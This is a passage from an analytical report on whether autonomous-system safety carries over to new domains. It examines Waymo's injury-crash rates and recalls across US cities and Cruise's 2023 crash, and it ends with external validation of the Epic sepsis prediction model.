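In their example, they deliberately gave a suite of 1,600 invented scenarios more bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic than the assumed domain. D, the distance between the suite and the estimated domain, still came out between 0.1% and 0.5%, and they called the suite highly representative. But they appear to have used the suite's own 1,600 scenarios as the observations of the domain, with the prior counting for only 5 to 20 more, so the estimated domain was bound to resemble the suite. The distance between the suite and the assumed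 domain is at least 8%, because bad weather makes up about 38% of the suite and 30% of that domain. A real test would need separate observations of the domain, and the paper lists the overlap between the two sources of data as a problem for future work.

Even an accurate distance could be a poor guide to safety, because a difference in sunny driving counts the same as a difference in floods. The distance between cities A and B in the earlier flood example is only about 0.1%, even though the vehicle fails ten times as often in city B. To judge whether a new domain is no worse, an assessor would have to weight each category by how often the system fails in it, and those failure rates are hardest to measure for rare situations.

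## Did robotaxi safety carry over from city to city?

Waymo offers the best real test of whether reliability carries over. It has taken its robotaxis into more than a dozen US cities, and for five areas it publishes how far the cars have driven, how often they crash, and how often human drivers crash on comparable roads.

### How Waymo enters a city

In a new city, Waymo employees first drive the cars by hand to map the streets and collect other local data. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. Waymo planned to begin this stage in downtown Minneapolis and spread outward, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025). Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares the cars' driving in each new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities, and refines the software where necessary. The company says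 it finds fewer of these peculiarities with every city.

Once the specialist leaves the car, only employees may ride at first. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that by late August 2026, dozens of cars in Denver had been carrying employees for more than a month. Waymo then invites people from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to everyone. It runs separate driverless tests for airports and freeways, which may come later. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

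These steps used to take years. Waymo (2022) dates its first Phoenix riders to 2017 and its first driverless rides for the public there to 2020. Later cities moved faster:

| City | First driverless trips | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Dallas | winter 2025–26 | 4 August 2026 | about 8 months |
| San Antonio | winter 2025–26 | 14 October 2026 | about 10 months |
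| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | about 3 months |

Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024, then began service in Austin in March 2025, Atlanta in June 2025 and Miami in early 2026. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day in February. Nashville had public riders by July, and Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed around the start of September.

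The shorter interval is weak evidence of safety, because it mainly reflects how soon Waymo was satisfied with its own tests. Permits also affect the timing. California approved Waymo's service in San Diego only in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*. In New York, testing stopped when the company's permits expired, and Vital City's *Methodology* finds no legal route to commercial service there.

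Press reports give different numbers of cities because they count different things. Waymo counted 10 metropolitan areas with public riders in February 2026 and 14 in September. Herger (2026), in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, counted 15 in September, probably by including Las Vegas, where the cars had been driverless since July but had carried only employees and guests at first. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that anyone could hail a ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo was still admitting riders gradually. The safety data cover only five areas, whose miles add up to the whole published total, so the data include no driving in Miami, Nashville or Dallas.

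### Injury crashes in five areas

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. The table counts every crash in which anyone was reported hurt, inside or outside the robotaxi, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
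| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Across the five areas, the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest, while Waymo's highest injury crash rate is 1.7 times its lowest. Waymo's rates are based on 183 injury crashes in total. If its true rate were the same in every area, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time, so the data don't show that any area is harder for the cars than the others.

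We can also forecast the cars' injury crash rate in each area from the other four, and check the forecast against the actual rate. There are two ways to make the forecast. One assumes that the cars have as many injury crashes per mile as they do elsewhere. The other assumes that their rate is below the local human drivers' rate by the same percentage as elsewhere.

| Area | Actual injury crashes | Forecast from crash rate elsewhere | Forecast from percentage reduction elsewhere |
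|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 67 | 28 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 55 | 56 | 150 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 41 | 24 |
| Austin | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 6 | 10 |

Waymo's crash rate carried over from city to city much better than its percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers. The overall reduction of 82% depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers. The reduction should be smaller in a city where people already drive safely. Even so, Waymo's cars had about 40% more injury crashes in Los Angeles than would be expected from their crash rate in the other areas.

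Waymo compares less favorably with human drivers in Los Angeles than in Austin because human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile there and Waymo's cars have more. The difference in human rates is based on a great many crashes, but Waymo's Austin rate is based on only 11. If Waymo's underlying rates in the two cities were the same, a gap this wide would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. Waymo's rates of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are nearly equal, at 0.24 per million miles in Austin and 0.28 in Los Angeles.

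Some of the variation in the human benchmarks may come from how police record injuries. San Francisco's benchmark has 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, while Austin's has 1.4. Part of this difference is probably real, since a car can injure a pedestrian or cyclist without its airbags going off. But Waymo acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may vary by location, and it corrects for them with a single national figure.

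Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear, a type that often depends on the driver behind.

### No serious crashes in Atlanta

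Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a company post from June, presents Atlanta as a clear case of consistent safety. In 5.4 million miles there, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had none. But with 1.2 expected crashes, a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time.

By the end of June, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, still without such a crash. The human benchmark there is 0.22 per million miles, so

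expected crashes = 8.624 × 0.22 ≈ 1.9

chance of none = e^(−1.9) ≈ 15%

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the cars' serious-crash rate is 0.35 per million miles, 1.6 times the human benchmark. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't rule out that the cars are in serious crashes more often than human drivers. The evidence is much stronger for airbag and injury crashes, for which Waymo claimed statistical significance in Atlanta. The cars had seven injury crashes there, compared with about 56 expected from human drivers.

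| Area | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance that human drivers would have so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 9 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 32 | 2 | practically zero |
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | about 3% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | about 15% |

Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta have all recorded zero serious crashes, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. In Los Angeles, the data show with 95% confidence that the serious-crash rate is at least 70% below the human rate. In Austin, they are barely enough to show any reduction. Atlanta would need about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to show with the same confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet there would reach that distance by about November. Waymo also doesn't count a crash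 as serious until it has the police report, so a recent zero could still change.

Most of the reason to expect few serious crashes in Atlanta comes from the other four areas, where the cars had three in 263 million miles, against about 56 expected from human drivers. Atlanta has had none so far. The chance of that was about 91% if the same low rate applies there, and 15% if the cars are only as safe there as human drivers. The local record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the low rate by six. Someone who ignored the other areas and started at even odds would now be 86% confident that the low rate applies in Atlanta. Someone who was already 90% confident because of the other areas would now be 98% confident.

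A city where robotaxi service has just started has almost no safety record of its own. Against the average human benchmark, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for serious crashes would take about 14 million miles without one, or more than a year at Atlanta's pace. Until then, the evidence that the cars avoid serious crashes in that city comes almost entirely from driving in other cities.

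Waymo argues that its process for approving a launch deserves more trust each time good crash data follow. This is reasonable, but the data cover only four moves to new areas after Phoenix. If we knew only that all four had gone well, the chance that the next would go badly could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Any greater confidence has to come from knowledge of the new streets and of how the system fails.

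### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within each area. For example, if human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, they average 3 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis drive three quarters of their miles downtown, the fair benchmark for them is 5.

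For injury crashes, Waymo also corrects for the 32% that US officials estimate are never reported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, and the Los Angeles reduction from 65% to about 49%. The overall reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and Waymo makes no such correction for those. The conclusion that the cars have fewer crashes therefore holds without the correction, but the size of the reduction in some cities depends on it.

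Comparisons can also mislead when they count crashes for human drivers but vehicles for robotaxis. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles, while a robotaxi company usually counts one vehicle of its own. In 2022, human drivers in the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo counts vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

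The adjustment can't account for time of day, even though human crash rates are higher late at night, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo also publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that "safer than humans" is too low a standard because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's comparison shows whether replacing an average driver with a robotaxi reduces crashes, but not whether a robotaxi is as safe as a careful driver.

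Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property claims than recent models, according to a study of liability claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Waymo, 2024). Compared with all cars, they had 92% and 88% fewer. Newer technology therefore explains little of the difference, although CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's figures might look less impressive beside those of new cars with modern safety features.

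Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that 52% of the driverless cars in them were empty. In one sample, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless-car crashes and 66% of human-driver crashes. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how many happen per mile. Occupied robotaxis may also drive different routes at different times than empty ones.

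Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't explain the drop in airbag crashes.

These figures are also limited because they count only crashes in which the robotaxi makes contact with something. They leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything, or brakes so suddenly that two other cars collide without touching it. Waymo excludes no-contact crashes like the second example because police data on human drivers also exclude them.

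### What changed along with the city

None of the five areas gets much snow, so the data can't show how the cars handle it. Denver does get snow, but Waymo first carried public riders there two months after the data end. Waymo also chooses which cities to enter and where to operate within them, so success in the five areas is weaker evidence about places it has so far avoided.

Waymo also prepares for a city with detailed maps, which give its local testing a head start and which the cars use as they drive. The published rates therefore come from streets that Waymo has mapped, and are weak evidence of how the same software would perform in an unmapped town. People disagree about whether self-driving cars need such maps.

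The cars can also call on remote assistants. In response to critics of this arrangement, Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that an outside auditor has approved the programme. The crash rates therefore reflect the performance of the software and the staff together, and a new city can expect the same result only if its cars get equally good help.

The software changed as well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a cycle in which the company finds poor driving in its records, trains the system to do better, and releases a new version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its first four areas by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the miles in the current data come from the first half of 2026.

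Pooling software versions makes it harder to compare the areas, because Phoenix's driverless record goes back years and Atlanta's is recent. If Atlanta's streets are harder to drive but the newer software is better, the two effects could cancel out and leave similar crash rates. Comparing the areas over the same months would help to separate these effects. But at Waymo's average rate, Atlanta's 3.2 million miles in the spring of 2026 would produce only about two injury crashes, far too few for a useful comparison. Waymo gives this loss of statistical power as its reason for pooling versions.

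Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) says the launches in these newest cities also introduced a new vehicle and a new generation of the driving system. The safety record from older miles is still relevant, but an assessor has to justify applying it to a different car as well as a different city.

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. A low crash rate on city streets doesn't mean the rate will also be low on freeways, where crashes happen at much higher speeds and stopping is more dangerous.

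### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

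The IIHS researchers did their own analysis, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Jang found that such descriptions often leave out relevant facts. Among crashes for which a company had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, an AI model that read only the descriptions judged 46% not worth reporting to police, because the descriptions didn't mention police. If the IIHS researchers missed crashes in the same way, Waymo's true rate would be higher than 1.28, but it would have to more than triple to match the human rate.

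The overall reduction may also not have held in every city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reported that it did not extend to Texas, where Austin was the only city in the study. Waymo had not yet opened to the public in Austin when the study period ended, so the Texas result probably rests on few miles. Waymo's later data show an 84% reduction in injury crashes there. The two results cover different kinds of crash, so the later one doesn't prove that the earlier one was due to chance.

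The Swiss Re study offers a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine property claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles across four cities. A 92% reduction in injury claims implies that human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance, two claims suggest a reduction of at least 70%. But two claims are too few to compare the four cities, so the study is stronger evidence of Waymo's overall safety than of its consistency between cities.

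Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a statement published by Waymo that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions from the June 2026 data. The similar injury-crash rates in the five areas support this view, although there is still little evidence on serious crashes in Austin and Atlanta.

### What other companies disclose

There is much less evidence about other robotaxi companies. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox must report US crashes to the same federal database as Waymo. But as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains, crash counts alone can't show which company is safer, because a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash. Several reports may also describe the same crash. Jang notes that only a few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In 2025, Tesla made outside analysis harder by marking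 the crash descriptions in its reports as confidential.

The US reporting rules do not apply to the robotaxis that Baidu runs in China. Baidu announces how many rides it has provided, but without a crash count for the same rides, there is no way to calculate a failure rate.

Jang's method compares types of crash, so it doesn't need mileage. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo, the figure for driverless cars was 14, with a plausible range of 0 to 45. That range is too wide to tell whether other companies' cars match Waymo's even on this measure, and the method can't measure how often any of them crash.

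## Which failures appeared when robotaxis met new conditions?

Waymo's crash figures exclude incidents in which a car passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. These incidents show more about how the cars handle unfamiliar conditions than the crash averages do. Many are on record because US companies that find a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, so the cars can stay in service. Waymo writes its own recall reports, so they give the company's view of what went wrong.

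| Recall | Cars | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update | More violations, and a new federal inquiry |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Permanent fix still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and closer planning around closures | Eleven more cases in October and November |
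| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips | Permanent fix still in development on 30 November |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update | Too recent to judge |

The cars share their software, so each recall covers most or all of the fleet. The rising numbers mainly reflect the fleet's growth.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers in Georgia and Texas generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. The car passed in front of the bus, close to students getting off, and turned left around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation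 on 17 October 2025.

Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet had by mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With that release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly predicted that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo says this had not happened with earlier software.

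Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then the company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by early December the Austin school district had counted at least 19 since the start of the school year, School Bus Fleet reported. The district said that five of them came after Waymo wrote to reassure it on 5 November. Those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update, but later violations could not have. Education Week (2026) reports 23 violations by late January and quotes the district as saying that they continued after the December recall. The district's total is higher than Waymo's 12 partly because Waymo counted only citations up to 14 November that it traced to this fault.

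At least one later case had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software fix may have worked, since the car did wait, but the car and remote staff together still failed.

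In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said the update was complete. It also gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but these must be older figures. Only five of the 19 came after 5 November 2025, so even if all six in Atlanta did too, that would be only 11 of the 25.

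The evidence shows that the update did not fully fix the fault, but it may still have reduced violations, even though most of them happened afterward. The fault was widespread for about two months before the update, and roughly eight months of school followed it. If the update had cut the rate of violations by three quarters, about as many would have happened after it as before, even with no growth in the fleet.

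In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo did not agree to the Austin district's request to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day. In January, Waymo said its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week.

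If that means 3,000 encounters and one recorded violation a week, the cars would fail about once in 3,000 encounters. The true rate could be higher, because cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations, and a violation elsewhere might go unrecorded. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and whether its approach varied by place. Both answers are needed to compare cities.

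### Floods in San Antonio

Waymo had carried public riders in San Antonio for about two months when heavy rain exposed another fault. On 4 April 2026, an empty car had to be pulled out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 April, a second empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water carried it into Salado Creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026).

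The car had detected the water, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads the software could slow the car, but not stop it, for a flood that might be too deep to cross. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, when Waymo began its first driverless trips in San Francisco, so the fault had probably been present for years.

Waymo changed its operating limits on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It also stopped carrying riders in San Antonio for several weeks, its longest pause there until then. In The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), a spokesperson called the problem "an area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads.

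These limits reduce how often a car encounters a flood (p in the earlier formula for the failure rate), but not the chance that it fails when it does (f). They also depend on Waymo predicting where the water will be, which is difficult in a flash flood. Miles driven without incident under the limits are evidence that the limits work, but not that the cars can now handle deep water. Showing that would require testing the permanent fix, which Waymo was still developing in May.

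### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo tested on California freeways for years before it offered public freeway rides there in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The freeway service began in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and later expanded to Miami and Austin.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

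The remedy went further than the spring measures. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote staff to help more. It started updating the cars on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

The cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents, which list eight cases between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

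In the last three cases, cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Press reports disagree about the date. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 November, but the recall papers' date of 9 November is more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places the cases in the previous week. A day after the closure incident, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

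California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It said the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the corrections made after May. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The company still tests on freeways with a specialist in the driver's seat. California will lift the restriction once Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

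The eleven episodes happened within six weeks, after a fix aimed at the same problem, so it is hard to accept Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents". On 19 November the company filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, and on 30 November it was still working on the remedy.

The 14 weeks without failures between the return to freeways and 1 October are only weak evidence that the update worked. The spring cases fell on three dates in about six months of public service, or roughly one every nine weeks. At that rate, a 14-week stretch without failures had about a 20% chance of occurring even if the update did nothing. The stretch would have had to be three times as long to bring that chance below 1%. This calculation counts dates instead of cars because cars that failed on the same day did not fail independently.

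### Police officers directing traffic

A second recall filed on 19 November concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed this recall after a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

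The highway patrol incident happened days after that update, probably on 10 November. Officers had set up a "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down anyway because the officer's intention was clear. A driver can treat a hand signal at a junction and a weaving patrol car as versions of the same instruction, but one of the Waymo cars updated to handle hand signals still responded wrongly to the patrol car.

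Hogan argues that this social side of driving was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis, and that companies will have to solve such problems as they come up. That may be too pessimistic, since a system that understood the purpose of police instructions could respond sensibly to new ones. But the autumn cases offer little evidence that Waymo's fixes were producing that kind of understanding.

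### Power cuts, fire engines and Cruise

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating each as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late. Koopman had warned about this kind of surge. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, though only another large power cut would fully test that change.

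A fault in a company's own system can also stop a fleet. The Next Web reports that a malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan.

Stopped cars are especially dangerous when they block emergency crews. In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis from Waymo and its rival Cruise got in its way, including by driving into the scene of a fire. That August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet. Companies therefore have good reason to make their cars move out of the way, but the school bus fault shows that such a rule can cause a different failure.

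Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, stopped operating after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its service nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 cars in November to change how they respond after a crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

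Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the time of the crash. Based on Waymo's benchmark for the Bay Area, human drivers would have had about two crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. One such crash therefore did not prove that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers on average. Cruise lost its permits because of what its car did after the impact, and because the DMV no longer trusted what the company told it.

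### What the cases have in common

In several cases the car noticed the hazard and then made the wrong decision. It slowed for the water before driving into it, and it stopped for the school bus before moving off. On the freeway, the software sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of a construction zone. A test of whether the cars can recognise buses or floods could have missed these faults, because the mistake was in how the software weighed one rule against another. The Phoenix cars that failed to recognise ramp closure signs are an exception.

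Waymo's cases also barely changed its crash averages, because most involved no contact. The worst outcome near a school was in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough, so it is not yet clear that it made an error. Even if one in 100 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, 50 passes would be expected to add only half an injury crash to the 183 in Waymo's record up to June 2026. A parent could reasonably give those passes far more weight than they have in the crash averages.

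Crash counts are more useful when a company has trouble with ordinary driving. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which provides robotaxis through Uber, after 16 crashes in Dallas in four months. The Next Web reported that the agency referred to "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability".

Several of Waymo's remedies kept the cars out of the conditions where they had failed. This is often the right first response because a company can do it within hours, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. But it shrinks the domain, and any clean record that follows applies only to the conditions that remain.

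### New conditions or more miles

A growing fleet will meet more rare situations even if it never enters a new city, so a new kind of failure does not always mean that reliability has failed to carry over. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology, and had driven 271 million by the end of June 2026, more in that year than in its whole history before it. A fault that appears once per 100 million miles could easily have stayed hidden until July 2025, but then had an 82% chance of appearing within the next year.

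The San Antonio floods are the clearest evidence of failed transfer. The city probably accounted for less than 1% of all the miles Waymo had driven by that April, because the service there was so new. At 1%, if the risk per mile were the same everywhere, the chance that two particular floodings would both happen there would be 1 in 10,000. Both came in the same month, so it is safer to count them as one event, which would still have only a 1 in 100 chance of happening there. The software was the same as in other cities, but its weakness mattered more in San Antonio because a car there was more likely to meet deep water on a fast road.

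In the spring freeway cases, reliability probably also failed to carry over, here from city streets to freeways. The cars had encountered closures on city streets, but not ramp signs and long rows of cones at freeway speed. Greater exposure also played a part, since the cars had driven on freeways for years in testing and the problem became visible only after public service began. A fix designed around the spring closures did not work reliably at the autumn ones.

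Waymo attributes the school bus violations in Austin and Atlanta to its August software update, which every car in the fleet received. Both cities were among Waymo's newest markets, but if its account is right, the violations came from the new software rather than the new locations, and the earlier software's record did not carry over to the update.

Limited exposure to rare events better explains the failures during the power cut and the Cruise crash. Both happened in San Francisco, where the companies had the most experience of dense city driving, and both involved events that a short driving record would probably not include. The collision at the intersection where an officer was directing traffic may have the same explanation, since officers direct traffic in every city.

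Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At the past year's mileage per car, that fleet would drive more than a billion miles a year, and a situation that arises once per 100 million miles would come up about once a month.

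## Do medical AI systems keep their accuracy at new hospitals?

Researchers have also tested the same medical AI system at multiple sites. They usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1. The AUC does not depend directly on how common the disease is, so a change between hospitals points to another cause, such as sicker patients, different equipment or a different definition of the disease.

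### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

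Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, while random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18%. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

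The move to a new hospital may explain only part of this gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the doctor's first response, such as ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores calculated after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the team, said Epic's definition mattered less to patients, though its analysis was not wrong. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

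To see how the hospital affects a model's accuracy, researchers have to test the model in the same way at several hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares the model's performance at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside tests of this model.

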